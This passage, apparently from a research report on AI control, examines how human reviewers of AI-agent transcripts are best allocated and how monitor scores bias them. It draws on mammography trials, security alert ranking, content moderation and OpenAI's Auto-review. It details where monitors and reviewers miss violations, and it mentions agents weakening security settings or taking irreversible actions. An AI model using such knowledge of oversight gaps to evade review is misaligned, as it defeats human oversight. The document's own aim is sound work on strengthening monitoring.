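Besides strict ranking, an operator can divide the budget by setting a fixed quota for each tier or choosing some cases at random.

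| Plan | High | Medium | Low | Violations that reach a reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict ranking | 230 | 270 | 0 | 31.6 |
| Ranking, then 50 at random from the rest | 230 | 221 | 49 | 31.3 |
| Fixed quotas | 200 | 200 | 100 | 27.3 |
| All at random | 1 | 10 | 489 | 0.25 |

With the quotas, reviewers find about four fewer violations, nearly all because 30 High cases go unread. The random share reduces the number found by only 0.3, because its 50 reviews are taken from Medium, where they would have found little anyway. Taking them from High would reduce it by 6.5. The random cases will turn up a violation only about once every two years, but they are useful because they give the operator some view of cases that the monitor scored as harmless.

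Quotas are more useful when the tiers change size. Suppose an update to the monitor adds 400 false flags to High. The tier now has 630 cases and a precision of 4.8%, still eight times that of Medium. Strict ranking would use all 500 reviews on High, reach about 24 violations and leave Medium unreviewed. Reserving 50 reviews for Medium would reach about two fewer violations that week. That may be worthwhile, because reviewers who never open a Medium case can't notice if that tier's precision has changed too.

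### Twenty escalations for 84 candidates

Suppose senior staff are also limited, to 20 escalations a week, and that reviewers of the High tier catch 80% of violations but also suspect 30% of harmless cases. The reviewers will have 84 candidates for escalation: 24 violations (0.8 × 30) and 60 harmless cases (0.3 × 200). At the same rates, the Medium tier would add about 80 harmless cases and one violation.

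If reviewers escalate candidates from High as they find them, they will use up the week's 20 places early on the second day, and fewer than six of the 20 will be real violations. They would do better to escalate the 20 they find most suspicious. Their rates correspond to a d′ of 1.37 and a criterion of −0.16. If d′ stays the same, raising the criterion to about 1.02 brings the total to 20 escalations. Reviewers then escalate 37% of violations and 4.5% of harmless cases, so senior staff see about 11 real violations, nearly twice as many as with the first approach, and nine harmless cases.

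Reviewers may also apply the stricter criterion to their verdicts. A reviewer who knows that no more cases can be escalated may start to close doubtful ones as harmless. About 13 violations that she would otherwise have recognised then go unrecorded, and estimates of the base rate based on her verdicts will be too low. The operator can avoid this by separating verdicts from escalation decisions. If reviewers record how suspicious each case is and someone escalates the top 20 afterwards, those 20 include the same 11 violations, and the other 13 stay on file as suspected violations that nobody has had time to investigate.

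Signal detection theory predicts that a cap changes reviewers' verdicts in this way, but the evidence is indirect. In the experiments by Manzey and colleagues, the extra task made some participants respond to fewer alarms, but there was no cap on how many they could act on. A direct test would give reviewers the same cases with and without a cap and compare their criterion.

### How security teams rank alerts

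Security operations centres, the teams that watch an organisation's computers for break-ins, also have more alerts than they can read. Ndichu and colleagues aim to rank alerts so that analysts cover as much real threat as possible in the time they have. Some detection tools take the analysts' time budget as an input, including Hopper, which looks for intruders moving between accounts. According to *After the Breach* (2024), when it is unclear whether someone switched accounts during a series of logins, Hopper raises an alert only if the series ranks high enough against past ones to fit the budget.

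The simplest way to rank alerts is by severity, but this is inadequate according to the surveys that Ndichu and colleagues cite. Whoever writes a detection rule usually sets its severity level in advance, so the level describes the attack that the rule is meant to detect. It doesn't reflect whether a particular alert is real or whether the affected machine matters. Security teams therefore add information about how critical the machine is, how its users normally behave and whether the activity matches that of known attackers. Ndichu and colleagues warn that organisations without an inventory of their machines are unlikely to benefit much from these methods.

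Ranking by confidence has the opposite problem. Moran (2026), in *Risk-Averse Alert Prioritization for IDS Using Subnormal Gaussian Fuzzy Models*, points out that it can bury serious attacks that are hard to detect with certainty. Moran combines the two in a single score,

R = s + κ × σ × log₁₀(h),

where s is the severity, σ is the uncertainty about the severity, h is the confidence that the alert is real (between 0 and 1), and κ sets how heavily doubt counts. The logarithm is negative whenever h is below 1, so doubt lowers the score. If κ is 1 and σ is a fifth of the severity, the overwritten notes score 2.0 and the copied records 7.7, although their products were equal. The formula leans strongly towards severity. Even with a confidence of 1%, the copied records would score 5.4, above a certain case of severity 5. That order makes sense only if a 9 is more than a hundred times as bad as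 a 5.

On two public datasets, Moran's method ordered the top 100 alerts much better than the alternatives when the detector performed badly (0.996 against 0.822, where 1 is perfect), but made little difference when the detector performed well. Moran assigned each machine an artificial importance based on the alert's identifier and attack type, so the results don't show how well the method would use real information about a business.

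Uetz and colleagues tested a wider set of signals on eight alert datasets. Besides severity, they scored each alert on how many alerts affected the same machine or user within a short time, how many different rules had triggered those alerts, how rare the alert was, and whether it came at irregular intervals. They measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen true alert ranks above a randomly chosen false one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. Severity alone averaged 0.72 and varied a lot between datasets. The best single signal averaged 0.87, and all five together averaged 0.92.

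These signals have counterparts in an agent queue. A session that sets off three different kinds of flag within ten minutes probably deserves attention before one that sets off the same flag 30 times. But four of the five environments behind the datasets were testbeds. The AUROC also measures the quality of the whole ranking, while a team that reads 0.5% of cases depends on the very top of it.

In *Adaptive Incident Prioritization for Security Operations at Scale*, Microsoft researchers Freitas, Gharib and Magenheim (2026) had security experts go through the full queues of 1,000 organisations and choose the incidents that analysts should investigate first, without seeing any automated ranking. The researchers then checked how many of the top ten incidents in each ranking the experts had also chosen.

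| Ranking | Share of the top ten that experts agreed with |
|---|---|
| Random | 9.5% |
| Most recent first | 13.7% |
| Number of alerts | 46.7% |
| Highest severity | 52.1% |
| Microsoft's method | 92.8% |

Microsoft's method treats an incident as a collection of features, such as the detector that fired, the attack technique and the type of machine. Rare features add more to the score than common ones, and each repeat of a feature adds less than the last. Security researchers also adjust the weights by hand, mostly to lower them for features that tend to be noisy. These adjustments account for much of the result, since the method's standard formula reached 78.6% without them or a limit on features per alert. Agreement with experts partly measures whether Microsoft's researchers share the same priorities. The method also ranks incidents by urgency, which can be low even for a real attack.

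In a sample of about 354,000 sessions, users kept Microsoft's default ranking 97.4% of the time. Reviewers could follow an agent monitor's ranking just as closely, and then mistakes in the ranking would determine which cases they read.

### When software acts without waiting for a person

The 500-review example assumes that nothing happens to a case until a person reads it. On social media platforms, though, software usually removes posts that look clearly harmful, keeps those that look clearly harmless and sends the rest to people. *QUEST* (2021), which describes Facebook's system, reports that the company relies on human reviewers for "ambiguous content" that is harder for computers to classify.

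This changes which reviews are worth most. Suppose that letting a violation through causes a loss of 10, blocking a harmless action causes a loss of 1, and the software picks the option with the lower expected loss when nobody reviews the case. An action with a 0.6% chance of being a violation goes through, with an expected loss of 0.06. An action with a 13% chance gets blocked, with an expected loss of 0.87, because it is probably harmless. An action with a 95% chance also gets blocked, with an expected loss of 0.05. A perfect reviewer would prevent these losses, so reviewing the 95% case is worth slightly less than reviewing the 0.6% Medium case. A review is worth most when the chance of a violation is one in 11, because letting the action through and blocking it then have the same expected loss.

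An operator who adds automatic blocking to a queue should therefore move some reviews from the top of the ranking to the uncertain cases below it. A few reviews should stay at the top because an agent that tries something clearly forbidden may need investigating even if the attempt failed. These costs don't account for that need.

Lykouris and Weng (2024), in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, find two faults in the usual method of sending reviewers every post that scores between two fixed thresholds. First, an average can hide a wide spread in how harmful posts are. A type of post that is usually harmless but occasionally terrible may deserve review more than a type that is always borderline. Second, fixed thresholds do not adjust for how busy the reviewers are, so the queue overflows in busy weeks, and in quiet weeks the software makes mistakes that reviewers had time to prevent.

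Their algorithm sends a post to a reviewer only if the expected loss from deciding without one exceeds the loss from the added delay. It estimates the loss from delay using the number of similar posts already waiting. They prove that the gap between the algorithm's average loss and the lowest loss the available reviewers could achieve grows with the square root of the time posts stay online. With software alone or people alone, the gap grows at least in proportion to that time. The proof assumes that reviewers are always right, so it probably overstates what deferring to real reviewers would achieve.

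The software also learns only from posts that people have reviewed, so its errors on a type of post it doesn't send them may never be corrected. To address this, Lykouris and Weng send reviewers a few extra posts just to learn from the verdicts, with at most one such post waiting at a time. They argue against permanently setting aside some reviewers for this work because that wastes reviewers' time when the queue is busy. Reviewing a fixed random share of agent transcripts still has an advantage, because it gives the operator a simple estimate of what the monitor misses.

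### Choosing between one reader and two

The strongest evidence for using an automated score to divide human attention comes from breast cancer screening. European programmes normally have two radiologists read every mammogram. In Sweden, the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) randomly assigned 105,934 women to that routine or to screening in which an AI system determined how many radiologists would read each mammogram.

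*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) describes the procedure. The AI system scored each examination from 1 to 10, and its makers had calibrated it to give each score to about a tenth of examinations. One radiologist read the examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10, which made up 7.2% of the total. The radiologists could see the scores, and for scores of 8 and above they could also display marks on suspicious areas. In both groups, they could escalate a difficult case to a consensus meeting, where two radiologists decided whether to recall the woman for further tests.

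The trial's main outcome was the number of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening missed and doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years of the last one. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports that outcome, and the other figures below come from both papers.

| | AI-supported reading | Two readers |
|---|---|---|
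| Women in the analysis | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled who did not have cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Consensus meetings | 2,023 | 1,958 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers that screening caught | 80.5% | 73.8% |

The AI-supported group needed 44.2% fewer readings, and its radiologists found 29% more cancers with almost the same number of false alarms. The number of consensus meetings hardly changed, so the work saved on first readings did not move to a later stage. The researchers had decided beforehand to accept an increase in interval cancers of up to 20%. The ratio between the groups was 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18), so the AI-supported method met that standard. The trial doesn't show that AI support reduces interval cancers, because the confidence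 interval includes 1.

The gain in MASAI can't be attributed entirely to the division of readings, because the radiologists also had the scores and the marks. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a systematic review, compares MASAI with two other prospective trials. In one, replacing one of the two radiologists with AI barely changed the number of cancers found (a ratio of 1.04). In the other, a single radiologist with AI support found 13.8% more. The review advises against averaging the three results because the trials addressed different questions.

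Every mammogram that the AI system scored in MASAI had at least one human reader, even when the score was 1, whereas nearly all agent transcripts scored Low have none. The trial therefore supports skipping the second reading of low-scoring cases, but it didn't test skipping the first. Cancer was also about 16 times as common among these women as violations are in the example.

MASAI does suggest a better use for some of the 500 reviews, which is to have a second reviewer read the High cases that the first reviewer cleared. A first reviewer with the rates above would clear 146 High cases, including six violations that she missed. Violations would therefore make up 4.1% of the cleared cases, about seven times the rate among unread Medium cases. A second reviewer who caught 80% of the missed violations would find nearly five, while the same number of reviews spent on Medium cases would find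 0.7. The second reviewer is likely to miss some of the same subtle cases as the first, but she would only need to catch about 12% of the six missed violations for the second reading to be the better choice.

### Automated review before a person sees the case

Operators can also reduce the load on people by having another AI system review cases first. In April 2026, OpenAI released a feature called Auto-review that does this for its coding agent, Codex. Codex normally works inside a sandbox, a restricted area where it can read files, edit a particular folder and run local commands. Actions outside the sandbox, many of them ordinary network requests, previously needed the user's approval unless the user had switched the restrictions off. With Auto-review, a separate agent approves or denies these actions.

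*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives a snapshot of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox, and Auto-review checked the other 720, which users would otherwise have had to decide on themselves. It approved 713 and denied seven. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the denials and stopped to ask the user after the other three.

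Users would not have made all 720 of those decisions carefully. Trębacz and colleagues report that users who face constant requests approve commands they don't fully understand, turn off the restrictions or write rules that allow far too much. Some OpenAI staff had allowed every command beginning with "python". In tests on artificial cases, Auto-review denied 90.3% of actions in which an agent went too far by itself, e.g. by weakening security settings or doing something irreversible. The human testers in Anthropic's Claude Code study denied about 14%, although on different cases.

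Filtering on this scale can make dangerous actions a much larger share of what people review. Suppose that two of the 720 actions were dangerous. A user who approved actions by hand would see one dangerous action in every 360. If Auto-review caught 90% of the dangerous actions, about one in four denials would be dangerous, which may help the people who review denials stay alert. The dangerous actions it missed, about 20 in every million actions, would be among the 713 approvals, which no user is asked about. OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation also notes that the feature evaluates only requests to cross a boundary, so the 9,280 actions inside the sandbox need some other form of monitoring.

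The cases left after filtering are also harder to judge. Suppose an operator puts a filter in front of the High tier, and it removes the 100 most obviously harmless cases without removing any violations. The reviewer would have wrongly suspected perhaps five of those 100. She now reads 130 cases instead of 230, which frees 100 reviews. But she still suspects 55 of the remaining 100 harmless cases, so the candidates for escalation fall only from 84 to 79, and the limit of 20 escalations is almost as tight as before. Her false alarm rate rises from 30% to 55%, and her d′ drops from 1.37 to 0.72. A manager who compared her results before and after the filter might send her for retraining, even though she judges each remaining transcript exactly as she would have before.

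## Judging how far a displayed score sways the reviewer

High cases are more likely to be violations than Medium ones, so a reviewer who is more suspicious of them isn't necessarily biased. She would lose useful information by ignoring the tier. To tell whether a score sways her too much, an operator first needs to know how much it should sway her.

### When a score should change the verdict

Bayes' rule gives the answer in its odds form:

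odds after reading = odds in the tier × strength of the reviewer's evidence.

The strength of the reviewer's evidence is its likelihood ratio within the tier. Suppose she notices that the agent switched off a log just before copying a file, which within each tier is ten times as common among violations as among non-violations. In the High tier, the odds of a violation start at 30 to 200 and rise to 300 to 200, a probability of 60%. In Medium, they start at 12 to 1,999 and rise to 120 to 1,999, which is just under 6%. In Low, the probability is still below 0.1%.

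The same evidence can justify different verdicts when the scores differ. If the reviewer's job is to give the more probable verdict, she should record a violation when the score is High and close the case when it is Medium. For a Medium score, reaching even odds would take evidence about 170 times as likely if there was a violation as if there wasn't.

Following the score in this way has an awkward consequence. A reviewer makes the fewest errors in a tier when she sets her criterion at

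c = ln(harmless cases ÷ violations) ÷ d′.

For a reviewer with a d′ of 2.12, like reviewer A in the earlier table, the criterion is 0.89 in High and 2.41 in Medium. Although her use of the score is perfectly rational, she catches 57% of the violations she reads in High but only 9% of those she reads in Medium.

An operator who wants to catch those violations should ask the reviewer to weigh the cost of each kind of mistake instead of picking the more probable verdict. The score should still affect how likely she thinks a violation is. If a missed violation is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, she should report any case with more than about a 1% chance of being a violation. In the Medium tier, this lowers her criterion to 0.24 and she catches 79% of violations, but she would also raise about 190 false alarms if she read the whole tier.

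### Counting the same evidence twice

The factor of ten is valid only if it holds among cases in the same tier, which is doubtful when the monitor's score and the reviewer's judgment are based on the same transcript. If the monitor rates cases High partly because an agent switched off a log, many harmless cases rated High will also contain a switched-off log.

Suppose this happens in 80% of all violations and 8% of all harmless transcripts, a factor of ten. Within the High tier, it might appear in 95% of violations and 90% of harmless transcripts, a factor of only 1.06. Seeing it there raises the chance of a violation from 13.0% to 13.7%. A reviewer who multiplied the tier's odds by ten would get about 60%, because she would have counted the log twice, once through the tier and once through her own reading.

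Economists use the term correlation neglect for the mistake of treating overlapping signals as independent. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) models a person who makes this assumption when she combines her own signal with an AI system's. If the two overlap, the AI system's signal gives her less new information than she thinks, and she becomes too sure of her conclusion because she counts the shared part twice. Bennouna (2026), in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, finds that a more capable AI system can make such a person less accurate. Trusting the system too little may partly offset the mistake.

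In an experiment described in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) found that professional radiologists seemed to give AI predictions too little weight and also mistakenly treated them as independent of their own information. The predictions didn't improve the radiologists' performance on average, but contextual information that the AI system lacked did improve it.

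Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless people can learn to avoid these errors, cases should go either to a person or to the AI system, and rarely to a person with AI help. AI control can't fully adopt this arrangement, because its human reviews exist partly to catch the monitor's mistakes. But the result on contextual information suggests that a reviewer can add most by gathering information that the monitor's score can't already include. In the backup example, she could ask the user whether he wanted wider permissions, or test whether the repair works without them.

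If the score sways a reviewer's verdicts, they are no longer an independent check on the monitor. Suppose the High tier contains 30 violations and 200 harmless cases, and a reviewer catches 80% of the violations whether or not she sees the label. If she wrongly flags 2% of the harmless cases without the label, she reports 28 violations. If seeing the label raises that rate to 30%, she reports 84, and the monitor looks nearly three times as precise as it is. An operator who then trained the next monitor on her verdicts would pass on the current monitor's mistakes.

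### Measuring the pull of a score

One way to measure a score's influence is to ask for a judgement before and after the reviewer sees it. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a pathology study in which people estimated the percentage of tumour cells with an AI estimate to help them, uses

reliance = distance moved ÷ (distance moved + distance still left to the AI's number).

If a reviewer would rate a case 3 on her own but settles on 6 after seeing a score of 8, she has moved three of the five points toward the score, so her reliance is 0.6. A reviewer who ignores the score has a reliance of 0, and one who adopts it has a reliance of 1.

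The study measures automation bias separately. It counts only cases where the person's own estimate was correct, the AI's was wrong, and the person's estimate with AI help was also wrong. This leaves out errors the person would have made anyway. But everyone has to judge the same case twice, and the first judgement may affect the second.

Comparing two groups avoids that problem. Green and Chen (2019), in *Disparate Interactions*, asked 554 laypeople to predict how likely criminal defendants were to miss court or be rearrested if released before trial. Each person judged 25 defendants on a scale from 0% to 100%. One group read a short profile of each defendant, and the other also saw a risk score from a statistical model. On average, seeing the score moved predictions 61% of the way from the first group's predictions towards the model's.

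The score influenced people too little if the aim was accuracy. Green and Chen graded each prediction as 1 − (prediction − outcome)², so a perfect prediction gets 1. People without the score averaged 0.756, people with it averaged 0.786, and the model alone would have averaged 0.807. Of the 156 participants who described how they used the score, the ten who followed it completely did best and the nine who ignored it did worst.

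Double counting may explain part of this. The model had already used each defendant's age, offence and record, and the profiles added only race and gender. Green and Chen describe participants as "essentially double-counting" features such as earlier convictions. When the model's number was higher than the first group's prediction, it also moved predictions further for black defendants (68% of the way to the model's number) than for white defendants (54%).

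Participants' ratings of the model's accuracy were unrelated to its actual accuracy on their 25 cases, and the more confident they were in their own predictions, the worse they did. However, they could tell roughly how strongly the score had influenced them. If reviewers are similar, asking them how much they rely on the monitor may be informative, but asking whether it is accurate probably isn't.

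A score may also change what people care about. In a later paper, *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts* (2020), Green and Chen worry that risk scores make officials attend to risk at the expense of other goals. *Unexpected Consequences of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, NeurIPS's summary of a talk on their joint experiments, reports that participants became more risk-averse. A harm score beside a transcript could similarly draw a reviewer's attention to the damage and away from whether the user had asked for the action.

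### What happens when the score is wrong

The clearest evidence of over-reliance comes from experiments that deliberately give people wrong suggestions. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for reporting how suspicious a breast finding is. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, supposedly from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

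| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Wrong suggestions lowered accuracy far more among inexperienced readers, but even very experienced readers were right less than half the time when given one. Inexperienced readers were also more likely than the others to follow a suggestion that was too high.

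These drops overstate the harm that wrong suggestions caused. Diagnostic Imaging notes that nobody read the mammograms without AI help, so part of each drop may come from correct suggestions raising the first column rather than wrong ones lowering the second. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, adds that the system was simulated, that real systems are wrong much less often than 12 times in 40, and that no patient's care depended on the answers.

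Accuracy on wrong suggestions is also a misleading measure by itself. Someone who always followed a system that was right 90% of the time would err on every wrong suggestion but still be right 90% of the time overall. In the 40 test cases, always following the system would have given 70% accuracy, whereas the inexperienced readers' accuracy rates on right and wrong suggestions imply about 62% overall. They accepted most of the wrong suggestions and rejected about a fifth of the right ones. They had trouble judging when to trust the system, so telling them to trust it less would not have fixed this.

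One experiment used written cases, which are closer to the transcripts that reviewers read in AI control. Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, gave 20 radiology residents 15 invented breast-imaging reports. Each report included the line "AI estimated malignancy risk: XX%" and a statement of the AI's interpretation. Every case had two versions, one with a sensible estimate and one with an estimate that was wrong by 33 to 80 percentage points. Each resident saw only one version of a case and chose what to do next, such as a biopsy or a routine follow-up.

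The ten early-stage residents chose correctly in 77.3% of cases with a sensible estimate and 45.3% with a wrong one. For malignant cases, where the wrong estimate was too low, their accuracy fell from 92% to 48%. The ten advanced residents, who had all completed a placement in breast imaging, were almost as accurate with a wrong estimate (89.3%) as with a sensible one (90.7%).

The two groups also differed in how they rated the AI estimates. On a five-point scale, the advanced residents' median confidence was 5 for sensible estimates and 1 for wrong ones. The early-stage residents' medians were 4 and 3. They noticed that something was off, but not clearly enough to act on it. With only ten people in each group, the size of the difference is uncertain, and the advanced residents may have stayed steady partly because the reports were short and contained everything they needed. As in the experiment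 by Dratsch and colleagues, nobody judged the cases without an AI estimate.

In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025), nine radiologists read 20 brain scans twice, once with real detection software and once without, at least four weeks apart. In half of the scans, the software had marked at least one harmless blood vessel as an aneurysm, a weak bulge in an artery. The researchers told the radiologists to look at the software's marks first.

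The three least experienced readers judged 30 such false marks between them. Without the software, they were certain there was no aneurysm in 19 of the 30, compared with only seven when they used it. Their recommendations for a follow-up MRI scan rose from nine to 21. Moderately experienced readers changed much less, and very experienced ones were certain in 19 of 30 both times.

But the software also helped the inexperienced readers. They found 69% of the real aneurysms without it and all of them with it, while their false alarm rate per patient rose from 19% to 34%, though this increase was not statistically significant. By a rough calculation, their d′ rose from about 1.4 to about 2.6, meaning they could tell aneurysms from harmless vessels much better, and their criterion fell from 0.2 to −0.9, meaning they were much more willing to report one. The researchers had selected scans on which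 the software either raised a false alarm or made no mistake, so the experiment couldn't show how readers cope when the software misses an aneurysm.

Two of the radiologists felt obliged to follow up on the software's findings even when they doubted them, because of the possible legal consequences. A reviewer of AI agents may be similarly reluctant to close a case scored High, even if she doubts the score, since a colleague could later ask why she dismissed it.

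When the AI output is mostly right, its influence can be useful. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* describes ten residents who read mammograms first without AI output and then with it. They changed 9.7% of their ratings, more often upwards, and the share of suspicious breasts they identified, using an expert panel's judgement as the reference, rose from 72.0% to 82.3%. An operator should therefore measure how much correct scores help as well as how much wrong ones harm.

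### When people overrule a wrong score

The best evidence that people can resist a wrong score comes from a software fault in a child-welfare service. Call workers at the child abuse and neglect hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide which reports to investigate. In August 2016, the county began showing them a risk score from 1 to 20 that a model calculated from government records. Workers needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate if the model's score for the risk of a child's removal from home was 18 or more.

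The county later discovered that some of the model's inputs were wrong, often because the system had returned a zero instead of the real count. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores and compared them with the scores the workers had seen and what they had done. Their data covered 11,802 reports from before and after the launch.

The workers used the score. They investigated about 45% of reports both before and after it was introduced, but they chose different ones. Among reports that the correct score would have placed in the "mandatory" group, the share they investigated rose from 58% to 71%.

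But the workers also used their own judgment. Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose true score was higher and about 30% of the rest. Later decisions suggest that they chose well. More than half of the families they investigated after an understated score went on to receive services, compared with 15% of those they investigated after other reports in that range. Among reports that should have led to a mandatory investigation, workers investigated about the same share no matter how low the displayed score was.

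Scores that were too high were harder to resist. Workers investigated 57% of the reports that the system had wrongly marked as mandatory, compared with 66% of all reports it marked that way. Below the top of the scale, De-Arteaga and colleagues found no clear sign that workers corrected overstated scores. Nobody knows how many of those reports workers would have investigated if they had seen the correct score, because the fault didn't affect reports at random and each report had only one outcome.

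The workers had advantages that a reviewer of AI agents may lack. They heard the call and could open the county's records, which still contained the correct numbers. They had also learned the job before the score existed, and most of the errors were small. A reviewer would be in a similar position if she could read a whole transcript and the monitor had scored only the first half. If the monitor had scored the whole transcript but misinterpreted it, she would have no correct record to check.

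The county's screen showed a number without explaining it. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that listing the model's inputs might have exposed the fault, but it might also have discouraged workers from opening the original records.

### When no flag appears

A missing flag also influences people. In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues tracked the eyes of ten breast-screening readers in Britain's National Health Service with a median of 14 years' experience. The readers assessed 60 cases without AI, then again six weeks later with software that marked an area only if its suspicion score was at least 10. The software missed the cancer in 14 of the cases, according to Hall (2026) in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*.

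The readers' median catch rate on the 14 cancers the software missed fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it, or from about ten cancers to five or six. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that the readers also looked at these cancers less often and for less time when using AI. The study is small, its cases contained far more AI errors than real screening would, and everyone read without AI first, but the readers had found most of the same cancers only six weeks earlier.

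The same shift of attention helps when the software is right. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025), radiologists detected cancer more accurately with AI support, while spending more time on suspicious areas and less on the rest of the breast. Similarly, a monitor that highlights one command in a long transcript could get the reviewer to that command sooner, but she may skim past an unmarked one a hundred steps earlier.

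The experiment closest to checking an AI agent's work used automated pass/fail checks rather than severity scores. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people six short programming tasks in two rounds of three. A coding agent wrote the code, and participants decided when it was ready to hand over. In each round, one piece of code was correct, one had a defect that made the checks fail, and one had a "silent" defect that the checks missed. Participants were told in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functions.

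Participants fixed 10 of 36 silent defects (28%) in the first round and 18 of 35 (51%) in the second, after the researchers showed them how their first three solutions had done. Of the 43 silent defects that participants failed to fix and rated their confidence on, 34 (79%) had a confidence rating of 4 or 5 out of 5. So a reviewer's confidence would be a poor guide to which of her "harmless" verdicts need a second look. Time was a better guide, since participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it.

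The researchers also found that participants went beyond the automated checks in 65 of the 71 cases, but in 23 of those the extra checking was generic, such as rerunning the example they already had. In one task involving a customer's bill, the agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the example might not reveal that, but testing a charge with an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero. In 35 cases, participants produced evidence that could expose the defect, but in five of those they looked at it and didn't realise what it meant.

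Most people checked something in both rounds. The improvement came from choosing better tests and understanding the results. This suggests that the operator of a review queue would learn very little from a log of whether the reviewer opened the transcript and ran a search. It would be more useful for the reviewer to write down what she expected to find in a violation and where she looked for it.

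Seeing an obvious failure may make people more careful, but perhaps not for long. When a silent defect came immediately after a task with failed checks, participants fixed 12 of 24 (50%). When one correct task came in between, they fixed 1 of 11 (9%). The second figure comes from only six people. Success rates also varied from 8% to 75% across tasks, though the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for the task. Overall, the success rate on silent defects was 39% before any visible failure and 40% after one, so there was no lasting benefit.

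A passed check, like a Low score, suggests there is nothing to find. The experiment doesn't show how much the passed checks misled people, because no group worked without them. Participants were also helping to produce the code, which could make them more careful or more eager to finish than an outside reviewer.

### How expertise helps

Bayes' rule would predict much of the gap between novices and experts in how far they follow the score. Suppose a monitor is right about 90% of cases, a novice is right about 70%, and their errors are independent. When they disagree, the monitor is right 79% of the time (0.9 × 0.3 against 0.1 × 0.7), so the novice should defer to it. An expert who is right about 95% of cases should keep her own view, because the monitor is right in only 32% of their disagreements. It is reasonable for the novice to defer, but her review then provides almost no protection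 when the monitor is wrong.

The kind of expertise matters. In the programming experiment, beginners fixed 17% of silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%. Experience with AI agents made no clear difference. Sánchez describes a trial in which 44 physicians, who had all completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy, worked with suggestions from a language model. Those whose suggestions contained deliberate errors reasoned less accurately. The trial had no untrained group, so we can't tell whether the course helped, but it clearly wasn't enough to stop the errors from affecting the physicians' reasoning. An operator choosing reviewers for a database agent's transcripts should therefore probably prefer someone who knows databases to someone who knows AI.

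Expertise seems to protect people better from false flags than from missing ones. In the aneurysm study, false marks didn't sway very experienced readers, but the breast-screening readers, with a median of 14 years' experience, missed many cancers that the software hadn't marked. The experiments are too small and too different to settle this. A plausible explanation is that an expert can examine a false flag and reject it, but has no prompt to examine something the software didn't flag.

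Experts can also ignore good advice. In another trial that Sánchez reviews, 50 physicians worked through difficult written cases with or without GPT-4. Their median scores were 76% with it and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The trial didn't establish why the physicians gained so little, but they may have asked poor questions or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression. When researchers attributed the same wrong advice to either an AI system or a human expert, it reduced physicians' accuracy by a similar amount.

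People may lose expertise if they always work with a score. In the three months before four Polish endoscopy centres introduced AI detection software, 19 experienced doctors found adenomas, growths that can become cancer, in 28.4% of colonoscopies. In the three months afterwards, they found them in 22.4% of the colonoscopies they still did without AI. Changes in the patients or the season could explain some of the drop. De-Arteaga and colleagues raise a related question about workers who join after a score is in place and so never learn to judge a case without it. A monitoring team that shows scores from a new reviewer's first day would face the same problem.

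### Evidence on agent transcripts

A search of preprints found no experiment that varies the severity scores shown to people auditing AI agents, though one may exist. The nearest case is in *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026), a paper on insuring the risks of autonomous AI. An expert checked suggested labels for 300 records of agents working on software tasks and accepted 295 (98%) unchanged. The suggestions may have been very good, or the expert may have been reluctant to change them. Telling which would have required a second expert to label the same records without seeing the suggestions.

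No one has directly tested how much a displayed score sways reviewers of agent transcripts, so the size of the effect is a guess. It could well be larger than in the aneurysm study, because people are more tempted to accept a score that is harder to check, and readers with the software in that study took only two or three minutes to review a whole scan.

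## Choosing when and how to show the score

Operators must choose a display without that experiment. In the backup example, the reviewer might see the monitor's 6 before she opens the transcript, after she records a verdict, or not at all. The screen might show "6", "Medium" or "0.6%", with or without the monitor's explanation, and the case might come right after the worst one of the week or in random order. Researchers in other fields have tested most of these choices, though rarely with targets as rare as violations.

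### Hiding the score

Operators can use a score to choose which cases people read without showing anyone the score. Suppose the example monitor used a single flag for both High and Medium cases. If reviewers read 500 of those 2,241 cases at random, they would see about nine violations a week, compared with 31.6 when they read the High cases first. The operator can put the High cases first without telling reviewers the tiers.

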